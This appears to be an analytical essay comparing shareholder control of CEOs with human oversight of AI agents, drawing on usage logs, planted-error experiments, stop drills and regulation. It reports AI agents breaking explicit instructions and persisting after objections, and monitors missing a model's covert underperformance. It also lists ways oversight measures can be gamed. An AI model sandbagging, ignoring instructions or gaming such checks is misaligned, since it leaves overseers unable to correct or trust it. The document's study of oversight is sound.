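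Adopting say on pay raised a company's market value by about 5 percent and later improved its profitability, but had limited effect on pay. One explanation is that shareholders use the annual vote to judge managers' overall performance, which gives managers a reason to improve results. The estimate applies to companies whose shareholders were evenly split over adopting say on pay. It measures the effect of having a regular vote, so we can't use it to tell what happens when a company loses a vote.

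The comparison also assumes that neither side can control which way a close vote goes. Heath and colleagues cite Laurent Bach and Daniel Metzger, who found that management wins a suspiciously large share of close votes on shareholder proposals. Managers can see early returns and lobby investors who haven't voted. If capable managers are better at this, the companies where a proposal narrowly passed will have weaker managers than those where it narrowly failed.

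### From a failed pay vote to an activist

Diligent Market Intelligence reports that five of the 19 Russell 3000 companies that lost a pay vote in 2024, about a quarter, faced activist demands in 2025, most often for the removal of the CEO or another director. This suggests that a failed pay vote leads to an attempt at removal, but the sample is small. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore also counted more failed votes, 27 in the first half of 2024 alone, and five out of 27 would be 19 percent.

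Diligent gives no rate for comparable companies. Activists made public demands at 579 US companies in 2025. If they could have targeted about 3,860 companies, the number implied by Glass Lewis's coverage, the ordinary rate was about 15 percent. At that rate, activists would target about three of 19 companies on average, and would target five or more by chance about one time in seven.

The 15 percent figure is rough, because Diligent's 579 targets include investment funds and very small companies. Companies that lose pay votes often have poor returns too, which attract activists regardless of the vote. A fair test would match each of the 19 with companies of similar size and performance that won their pay votes, as Del Guercio and colleagues did for their campaigns.

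The individual cases don't show a clear path from pay to activism either. JetBlue lost its 2024 vote with 76 percent opposed, and its second-largest shareholder later demanded that the airline save money by cutting its board from 13 directors to five. Paramount Group, an office landlord, lost with 50.3 percent opposed, and the investor that then bought a 5 percent stake wanted to discuss a merger. Harley-Davidson also narrowly lost its 2024 vote before H Partners' campaign against its CEO. All three votes may have reflected a wider unhappiness that would have attracted an investor anyway.

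Activists can also put pressure on a board by urging shareholders to withhold votes from its directors, without nominating rivals. *Pause, Pivot, Pressure* (Liekefett, Zaba and colleagues, 2026) describes a return of these campaigns in 2025. The investment firm Land & Buildings criticised pay at 10 companies that year, and shareholders re-elected every director it opposed. But at the freight company Forward Air, three directors stepped down after the annual meeting at which Ancora had urged shareholders to oppose them.

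### Whether shareholders are making up their own minds

Many investors own shares in thousands of companies and can't study every ballot, so they buy voting advice from firms such as ISS. In the elections that Aggarwal and colleagues studied, shareholders withheld an average of 3.77 percent of votes when ISS didn't oppose the director and 21.95 percent when it did. *Staying Alive* (Carter, Carlock and colleagues, 2026) found that S&P 500 pay plans that ISS opposed in 2026 got 28 percentage points less support than those it backed. But ISS tends to oppose plans that many investors would have disliked anyway, so these gaps exaggerate its influence.

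In *The role of proxy advisory firms* (2016), Malenko and Shen used a cutoff in ISS's procedure to isolate the effect of its recommendations on votes. ISS looked more closely at companies whose shareholder returns fell below a set level, so companies just below it were more likely to receive a negative recommendation than nearly identical companies just above it. In 2010 and 2011, a negative recommendation reduced support for a pay plan by about 25 percentage points.

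If the effect is still that large, ISS's opposition could lower a company's support from the average of 92 percent to 67 percent. ISS expects a board to respond when support falls below 70 percent. Of the 22 S&P 500 companies below that level in 2026, 21 had a negative ISS recommendation.

Some funds follow ISS's advice automatically, a practice known as robo-voting. Matsusaka and Shu (2022) present suggestive evidence that ISS slanted its advice under pressure from socially responsible investors who wanted to influence those funds' votes, so the advice may not simply reflect careful research on investors' behalf.

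Other evidence suggests that shareholders often decide for themselves. Heath and colleagues found that when mutual funds opposed a director, they went against ISS's recommendation about 64 percent of the time. The two findings are compatible because ISS supports most directors. Funds' independent objections are spread across thousands of directors, while ISS's opposition concentrates votes on a few. The high totals that researchers usually study are therefore the most likely to reflect ISS's advice. Even so, Aggarwal and colleagues found that when they accounted for both votes and ISS's recommendation, only the votes still predicted directors' departures.

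Boards don't seem to respond more to opposition from better-informed funds. Heath and colleagues used three measures of how informed funds were, including whether the fund company had looked at the firm's filings before voting, and none of them made a difference. A vote can therefore influence a board even if the voter knows little about the director.

Recent changes in investors' voting policies also make it harder to compare votes over time. Between 2024 and 2026, the number of Russell 3000 directors with less than 70 percent support fell from 337 to 255. Rourke and colleagues think improvements in governance explain some of the recent decline in lost elections. Alliance Advisors' *2025 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2025) attributes part of the decline in high opposition to investors' new policies on diversity, overcommitted directors, and environmental and social issues. If investors stop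 opposing all-male boards, support for those boards will rise even if the boards have not changed.

ISS has also changed its tests. For 2026, it began comparing CEO pay with performance over five years instead of three, according to Haynes Boone's *Key ISS and Glass Lewis Updates for 2026 Proxy Season*. It also became more lenient towards boards that can't get feedback from investors after low support in a pay vote, because the SEC's 2025 guidance had made large investors wary of giving any. ISS opposed 8.3 percent of S&P 500 pay plans in 2026, down from 9.2 percent. Carter and colleagues suggest that strong share prices and political scrutiny of ISS both contributed to the drop.

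That scrutiny includes an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025 to reduce proxy advisers' influence. J.P. Morgan's asset management arm and Wells Fargo have stopped using outside advisers for US votes and adopted their own AI-enabled systems, and Glass Lewis plans to replace its standard recommendations with advice tailored to each client. If investors rely less on the same two firms, opposition may become more scattered, and fewer directors may fall below 70 percent support even if as many shareholders are unhappy.

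Companies can encourage automatic voting too. ExxonMobil now lets individual shareholders give a standing instruction to vote with the board, including on director elections and major transactions. They can withdraw the instruction or vote differently at any meeting, but until they do, their shares count as support for the directors even if they never look at the ballot.

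## Usage logs and experiments: how often people stop AI agents

People who use AI agents can give their approval in advance, much as ExxonMobil's shareholders can. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, asks for permission before each action by default, but users can switch on automatic approval. They can still interrupt it, override its decisions or revoke its permissions.

Software can record each of these steps, so researchers should in principle be able to learn much more about how people control AI agents than about how shareholders control CEOs. But researchers can't tell from a log of when people stepped in when they should have done so.

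### Anthropic's study of its own users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sources. One is Claude Code, where the company can follow a piece of work from start to finish. The other is a random sample of 998,481 actions, such as running a command or sending a message, by AI agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't read the conversations, so they had Claude, the company's AI model, classify them.

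The table shows the main changes with experience and over time. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the AI agent stops.

| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (users with under 50 sessions) | over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | about 5% (users with around 10 sessions) | about 9% (experienced users) |
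| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |
| Length of the 99.9th percentile turn | under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | over 45 minutes (January 2026) |

Experienced users approved fewer actions in advance but interrupted more often. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, people can oversee an agent without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

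That is plausible, but the figures fit other explanations too. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Their turns may also be longer. If their turns last 1.8 times as long as beginners' turns, interrupting 9 percent of them produces the same number of interruptions per minute as interrupting 5 percent of beginners' turns. The two groups may also be different kinds of people. The comparison covers users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out the following February had averaged about five a day.

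The interruption rate also doesn't show how often users refuse an action when the AI agent asks for approval. Suppose beginners refuse an action in 10 of every 100 turns and interrupt another 5, while experienced users refuse in 3 and interrupt another 9. Experienced users then interrupt nearly twice as often as beginners but intervene in fewer turns overall, 12 rather than 15. Anthropic gives no refusal rate, so we can't tell whether experienced users actually intervene more.

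Many interruptions have little to do with mistakes. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions and attributed 32 percent to users supplying missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 percent came when the AI agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent when users had enough help to continue on their own.

Anthropic's staff intervened less often over the same months in which success on their hardest tasks doubled, so the AI agent probably improved, rather than the staff paying less attention. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and it could have missed the same mistakes as the staff. The doubling also applies only to the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure is an average for all sessions.

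Claude Code also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35 percent, was to offer a choice between approaches. These questions let users redirect the work without first spotting a problem. But the agent decides when to ask, much as a CEO decides what to bring to the board.

A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the actions by other companies' AI agents. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for complex ones. These figures are upper limits, because Anthropic found that Claude sometimes classified actions as having human involvement when they had none. Only 0.8 percent of actions, about 8,000 in the sample, seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

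Anthropic can't link these actions into whole sessions, see any later review in a customer's own systems, or reliably tell real work from tests. It also has a commercial interest in the results. It recommends against requiring people to approve every action, arguing that this would add friction without necessarily improving safety. Such a requirement would also make Claude Code less convenient to use, so Anthropic's figures are worth comparing with independent ones.

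### What public logs add

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected logs from programmers who had chosen to publish their sessions with AI agents. By September 2026 it had almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for beginners. But the agent asked for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns, so users interrupted more often than the agent asked, the reverse of Anthropic's finding.

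The two studies probably count questions differently. Anthropic had Claude work out why each turn ended, so its count would include questions asked in ordinary text. Baumann and colleagues appear to count only questions the AI agent asked through a special tool.

Users objected far more often after the AI agent had finished a turn than during it. They corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 percent of prompts. With interruptions included, they stepped in on about half of all prompts, so a study of interruptions alone would miss about nine-tenths of these cases.

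The rate also depends on what counts as an objection. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), for example, classifies a user's question as a correction if it expresses doubt about one of the AI agent's choices. A researcher who counted only explicit requests for a change would get a lower rate from the same logs.

Some interruptions come early enough for the user to redirect the work before the AI agent has changed any code. The step in which Claude Code finishes a plan and is ready to start made up 0.1 percent of all the AI agents' actions in SWE-chat, but 14.7 percent of the last actions before an interruption.

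A steady rate of intervention doesn't guarantee steady results, though. The share of sessions in which the AI agent wrote practically all the code that developers kept rose from under 20 percent in February 2026 to over 50 percent in the latest months. Users objected about as often in these sessions as in others. But a security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines of code from these sessions, nearly four times the 0.12 found where people wrote all the code themselves, though the projects may have differed in other ways.

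SWE-chat also leaves out sessions in which the developer abandoned the AI agent's work altogether, which is the most complete form of rejection. About 16 percent of the sessions it does include come from the company that makes the logging tool, and that company's programmers may not be typical.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions, over a quarter of them from an earlier version of SWE-chat. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the AI agent had done. The logs showed how the problem was solved in only 1,504 of these. In 91 percent of those, the AI agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. In 5.5 percent the developer took over, and in 3 percent the AI agent corrected itself.

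Tang and colleagues included only episodes in which a developer objected, so their data leave out mistakes that the AI agent fixed before anyone complained. They also couldn't see cases in which a developer quietly deleted or rewrote the agent's code. The share of all mistakes that people have to catch may therefore differ from nine out of ten.

In the most common type of episode, at 38 percent, the AI agent broke an explicit instruction. Some agents kept doing so after the developer objected repeatedly. Each objection would count as an intervention, even though it failed to redirect the agent. The overall rate of problems fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share involving broken instructions grew.

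### Revocations and other gaps in the data

These studies don't report how often people withdraw an AI agent's permissions or remove it from a role. That rate would be the closest equivalent to the rate of CEO dismissals, the measure on which corporate governance researchers have the most data.

In *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) gathered the largest public collection of logs, with 635,886 sessions from 40,565 projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Unlike SWE-chat, the collection includes sessions that failed or whose results nobody used. Richards and colleagues don't report how often people stopped the AI agents, but the data include how most runs ended, so other researchers may be able to count cancellations.

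Falling use is a poor substitute for a revocation rate. In the same data, sessions fell from about 3,000 a day in early April 2026 to about 840 a day by September. Some developers may have decided that the AI agent wasn't good enough, but others may have switched to a different one. The data don't include their reasons, just as a record that a CEO "stepped down" doesn't explain why.

Rejected work can be ambiguous too. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) examined 7,581 sets of code changes that GitHub's AI agent proposed. Developers often gave the agent the same task several times to explore different solutions, so an unused attempt might have been a useful experiment rather than a failure.

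AI companies hold much larger records. Microsoft researchers have analysed 13.5 million conversations with GitHub Copilot, but they published only totals, not the logs, according to Richards and colleagues. Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, partly to find out whether people without coding experience can direct an AI agent through technical work.

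OpenAI researchers have studied how people use Codex, the company's AI agent for programming and office work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) measure heavy use by output, task difficulty, running time and the number of agents working at once. More than 10 percent of users ran three or more agents simultaneously at some point each week, which must make it harder to watch any one of them.

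### Experiments with known mistakes

Researchers can't use logs to count mistakes that nobody noticed, but in an experiment they can plant mistakes and see who finds them. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

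In one task, the program had to total a member's charges, but the AI agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

The table shows how far participants got in the 71 hidden-defect tasks with usable results.

| Stage | Tasks | % of 71 |
|---|---|---|
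| Checked something beyond the automatic check | 65 | 92 |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 | 56 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 49 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 42 |
| Fixed it | 26 | 37 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages, for a total of 28, or 39 percent. In five cases, they had produced evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

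Dissanayake and colleagues use the term "oversight" for three things. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked the work. Behavioural oversight is what they do, such as running tests, reading code or questioning the AI agent. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

Participants did some extra checking in 92 percent of the tasks but fixed the defect in only 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix it, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had fixed the defect, averaging 4.1 when they had and 3.5 when they hadn't.

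Usage logs mostly record behavioural oversight, and more activity doesn't necessarily mean better oversight. Participants who fixed a hidden defect spent 62 percent of the task without typing, probably because they were reading and thinking, compared with 43 percent for those who missed it. They also took almost twice as long, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8.

In the experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden defects and beginners 17 percent, but participants with more experience of AI agents did no better than the rest. There were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Still, the result is a reason for caution about Anthropic's experienced users, because practice with AI agents could change how people supervise them without making people better at catching mistakes.

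The 39 percent success rate is not an estimate of how many defects people catch at work, because success ranged from 8 to 75 percent by task and one participant admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. The gap between checking and finding the defect is harder to dismiss, since participants knew the automatic check was incomplete and most looked further.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better display would help people oversee an AI agent that looks up information on the web. In their first study, 12 people used its existing display, a long list of steps and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the AI agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated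 it, and only three of the participants noticed.

A second study compared three ways of summarising an AI agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 percent of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. The tasks differed between the types of summary, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

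Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions and tested it on 12 new people. Those who spotted a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds, compared with 271 with the old display. But judging from the reported averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. With so few people, these differences are uncertain.

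### Whether supervision wears people down

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that these problems will get worse with use, because "oversight degrades the overseer." An AI agent produces more plans, actions and explanations than a person can follow, and it asks for approval so often that people stop reading the requests. As people do less of the work, they also lose the skills needed to judge it. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success when they train new models, the models may learn to produce whatever a tired person will approve.

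They also point out that people who disagree with an AI agent less over time may be giving in, even if the agent hasn't improved. This could explain the fall in interventions among Anthropic's staff.

One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an AI agent takes actions that people have to authorise as it works. Another objection is that clearer explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people rarely study explanations closely and may trust an AI agent more because it provides them. This fits what happened with the new display.

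The argument that people lose their skills is weaker, because it relies largely on research into older forms of automation, on self-reports and on studies of other tasks, such as writing essays with AI. Supervising an AI agent is clearly tiring, though. Most developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found it demanding even when their overall workload had fallen.

Interruption rates were stable over time in SWE-chat and rose with experience in Anthropic's logs, so there is no sign that people gave up on interrupting agents. But those rates don't measure whether people still caught the mistakes that mattered. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence that a single success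 makes people less careful.

The same experiment suggests that people can improve. Participants fixed 28 percent of the hidden defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after the researchers showed them how their first programs had performed. They were about as likely to do extra checks in both rounds but got better at recognising what the checks revealed. Some of the improvement may have come from practice. In ordinary work, people may never learn which defects they missed, so they have less chance to improve in this way.

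## Testing whether people can still redirect AI agents

A company could plant mistakes in the work of its own AI agents, as researchers did in the programming experiments, whereas nobody can make a CEO fail on purpose to see whether the board reacts. The measures researchers use for CEOs could still help the company decide what else to record.

| Evidence about CEOs | Possible equivalent for AI agents |
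|---|---|
| Dismissal | Revocation of permissions, or removal from a role |
| Redirection of a CEO who keeps the job | Override of an action or decision |
| Turnover-performance sensitivity | Overrides per actual error |
| Protest votes | Complaints and reduced permissions |
| Settlements with activists | Corrections made in conversation |

These pairings are analogies, not findings from research on companies or AI agents. The measure with the most support is overrides per actual error, because Dissanayake and colleagues counted how many hidden defects people fixed, which is close to it.

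Protest votes and settlements match the measures for AI agents less closely. A protest vote is usually only a warning, whereas an agent that loses access to a payment system can no longer make payments. Activists negotiate a settlement with the company, but a person who corrects an agent in conversation is giving it an instruction.

Regulators also reduce permissions. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reports that the state called the company's robotaxis an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents. The ban covered only freeways, so a count of fully revoked permits would not include it.

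### Two deployments with the same override rate

Suppose two companies each use an AI agent that takes 10,000 actions in a month. Testers plant 100 errors among each agent's actions, and the other 9,900 are sound. Staff at each company override 200 actions.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Planted errors stopped | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Sound actions overridden | 120 of 9,900 (1.2%) | 190 of 9,900 (1.9%) |

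Company B's staff objected to actions as often as Company A's staff did, but they were much worse at telling good work from bad. They missed 90 of the planted errors and objected to more sound actions. They still did better than staff who picked 200 actions at random, who would stop about two of the planted errors.

Like a CEO dismissal rate, a 2 percent override rate could mean strong or weak control. Claude Code users interrupt 5 to 9 percent of turns, and that rate could also mean either. Planting errors helps because it sets the number of failures in advance.

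Planting more errors also gives a more precise estimate of how often staff stop them. If staff stop 80 out of 100, the true rate is probably between 71 and 87 percent, but if they stop 8 out of 10, it could be between about 44 and 97 percent.

### Five measures

A company could combine the planted-error test with four other measures.

| Measure | Definition | Who could collect it | How someone could game it |
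|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors stopped | Share of planted errors that people stop before they take effect | The company using the AI agent, or an outside auditor | Plant obvious errors, or warn staff |
| Override rate on sound actions | Share of correct actions that people reject or change | Reviewers who check a sample afterwards | Approve everything, or relabel mistaken overrides as justified |
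| Time to full stop | Time from an authorised person's order to the last action by any copy | Whoever runs the systems the AI agent acts on | Stop the clock when the software acknowledges the order |
| Stop drills that succeed | Share of unannounced drills in which every copy stops within a set time and leaves the work in a safe state | An auditor or regulator | Hold drills at quiet times, or leave out failures |
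| Replacement cost | Cost of moving the work to people or another AI agent, including lost output | The company's finance staff, checked by a trial switch | Assume that a backup is ready when nobody has tried it |

The first two measures need to be read together, because staff can get a perfect score on either one without supervising the AI agent. If they reject every action, they will stop every planted error, and if they approve every action, they will never override a sound one.

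The best rate for people to override an AI agent's sound actions is probably above zero. If an agent is about to delete a customer database, someone who stops it to check has done the right thing, even if the deletion turns out to be correct. A company that punished every unnecessary override would teach its staff to wait until they were certain before stepping in.

Planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the testers need a way to block any that staff miss. A fake invoice for $10 million is easy to catch, but a copy of a real supplier's bill with a new account number is harder. Tests also cover only the failures that testers think of. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its monitors had mostly missed covert underperformance by one of its models.

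Stop drills need many repetitions as well. Even if 20 drills all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent. The person giving the order should be someone who would have to give it in an emergency, because a drill run by the engineers who built the stop function shows that it works but doesn't test whether the night shift can find it.

### California's disengagement reports

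California has tried something similar with self-driving cars. From 2014 it required companies testing them to report each "disengagement", when the safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. Cars with testing permits covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles press release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

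The reports left out simulations, private roads and testing in other states. They also left out cars operating under deployment permits, so a company's record could shrink just as it began serving the public. The DMV said it hadn't designed the reports for comparing companies.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives several reasons why such comparisons would mislead. Some companies didn't report driver takeovers that they considered unnecessary. Drivers could also come to trust a car and take over less often, even if the car hadn't improved. The lowest rate any company reported for 2019 was 76 disengagements per million miles, but a low rate could come from good cars, trusting drivers or selective reporting.

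Companies also tested on different roads. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles with identical software that needs a takeover every 50,000 miles on freeways and every 1,000 miles downtown. If one does 90 percent of its driving on freeways and the other does 90 percent downtown, the first will have about 12 takeovers and the second about 90.

In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that the same problems affect data on other AI systems. An event count may not measure the ability people care about, and it means little without the number of opportunities for the event. Conditions differ between users, and the company being judged often controls the records. An AI agent that drafts emails and one that moves money could therefore have the same override rate for different reasons.

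In April 2026 the California DMV adopted rules that replace disengagement reports. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says the old reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and didn't provide "meaningful safety insights". Companies now have to report a test driver's takeover only if a malfunction or degradation kept the system from driving reliably.

The new rules also require data on miles driven, immobilised driverless cars and hard braking. The DMV's February proposal defined hard braking as losing at least 3 metres per second of speed, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Companies can't easily dispute a definition this specific, but they still have some discretion over what counts as a malfunction.

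Dropping precautionary takeovers makes sense when judging cars but would be a mistake when judging human control, because a driver who takes over too early is at least watching the road and able to act. A regulator of AI agents would need to record precautionary takeovers separately from others.

California has also begun to regulate response times. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. When local officials close off an emergency area, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave.

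That second limit applies to the company's instruction, so a company could meet it while its cars were still in the way. A later rule comes closer to measuring the result. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the penalty applies when a car is in the way for more than 30 minutes.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to intervene only in AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in hiring, education and access to essential services, and safety components of some regulated products. An AI agent isn't classed as high-risk just because it acts on its own.

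According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interpret its output and to disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act doesn't clearly require companies that use high-risk systems to put the builder's oversight measures into practice. The builder must design the system for human oversight and may leave some measures to the user. The user must assign oversight to competent people with enough authority, monitor the system and suspend it when certain risks arise.

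They also doubt that stop buttons and rollbacks will work well for AI agents. If a shutdown depends on a triggering event, someone has to anticipate that event, which is difficult when an agent works in new situations. That objection is weaker for a button that a person can press at any time, though the person still has to notice the problem. Rollbacks have a more basic limit, because nobody can unsend an email or take back a payment that the recipient has already spent.

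These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that came into force on July 27 postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

Article 14 doesn't set a time limit for stopping a system or a minimum number of errors its overseers must catch. A company could install a stop button without showing that its staff can use it in time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) warns against treating "an available takeover button as proof of effective control." Drills and planted errors would provide better evidence.

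### Where the comparison with CEOs breaks down

A company has one CEO, who can make only so many decisions in a day, but many copies of an AI agent can run at once. If 1,000 copies each take an action every two seconds and stopping them takes two minutes, they will take 60,000 more actions before they stop. At the 0.8 percent rate in Anthropic's study, about 480 of those would be irreversible.

Having many copies of an agent also helps with testing, because a test on one copy gives some evidence about the others. Testers can repeat it hundreds of times, whereas a board can't repeatedly dismiss its CEO just to test its control. But the results may stop applying once the developer updates the model or the user gives it new tools, so the company would have to test again.

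Control over an AI agent is also divided differently from control over a CEO. A board can normally dismiss a CEO without permission from whoever trained them, but a company using an AI agent may depend on the developer for information about how the model works. The developer may be able to change the model or shut it down for every customer, while the company may only be able to cancel its own account. A drill in which the developer stops the agent therefore doesn't show that the company could have done it, so drills should record who gave the order and whose help they needed.

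The most serious difference is that a company can come to depend on AI agents so heavily that pausing them is too expensive, even if the stop button works perfectly. Suppose staff see a 10 percent chance that a fault in an AI agent will cause $5 million of damage, an expected loss of $500,000. If other staff can take over the work, pausing the agent for a day to check costs $50,000, and the company should pause it. If those staff left years ago and pausing costs $2 million, the company will probably keep the agent running. A five-minute stop drill would succeed in both cases, so it wouldn't reveal this dependence.

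Dependence on an AI agent differs from entrenchment because doing without the agent would impose a real cost on the company. That cost can grow until nobody wants to intervene. It can also affect decisions without leaving a trace in the record, as a poison pill can even when the board hasn't adopted it.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen to whole societies. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and staff institutions. As AI systems replace that labour, people lose some of their influence, even if each system does what its user asks. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose business to those that don't. If people expect AI to take over a skill, they also have less reason to learn it, so fewer can take the work back later.

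Rules that limit AI could slow this down, but Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to work harder to get around them as AI becomes more valuable. They propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and how much AI systems spend without supervision. These figures would measure how much people have delegated, and replacement cost would help show whether they could take it back.

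The difficulty of replacing an AI agent should be measured separately for rival products and for people. Competition between developers could make switching products easier every year while replacing agents with people becomes impossible. Similarly, shareholders can replace a CEO but can't easily run a large company without one.

How far this will go is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, people might keep enough of the work to stay in control. But a single company can become dependent on the AI agents that already exist. It could test whether it has by giving the agents' work back to its staff for a week.
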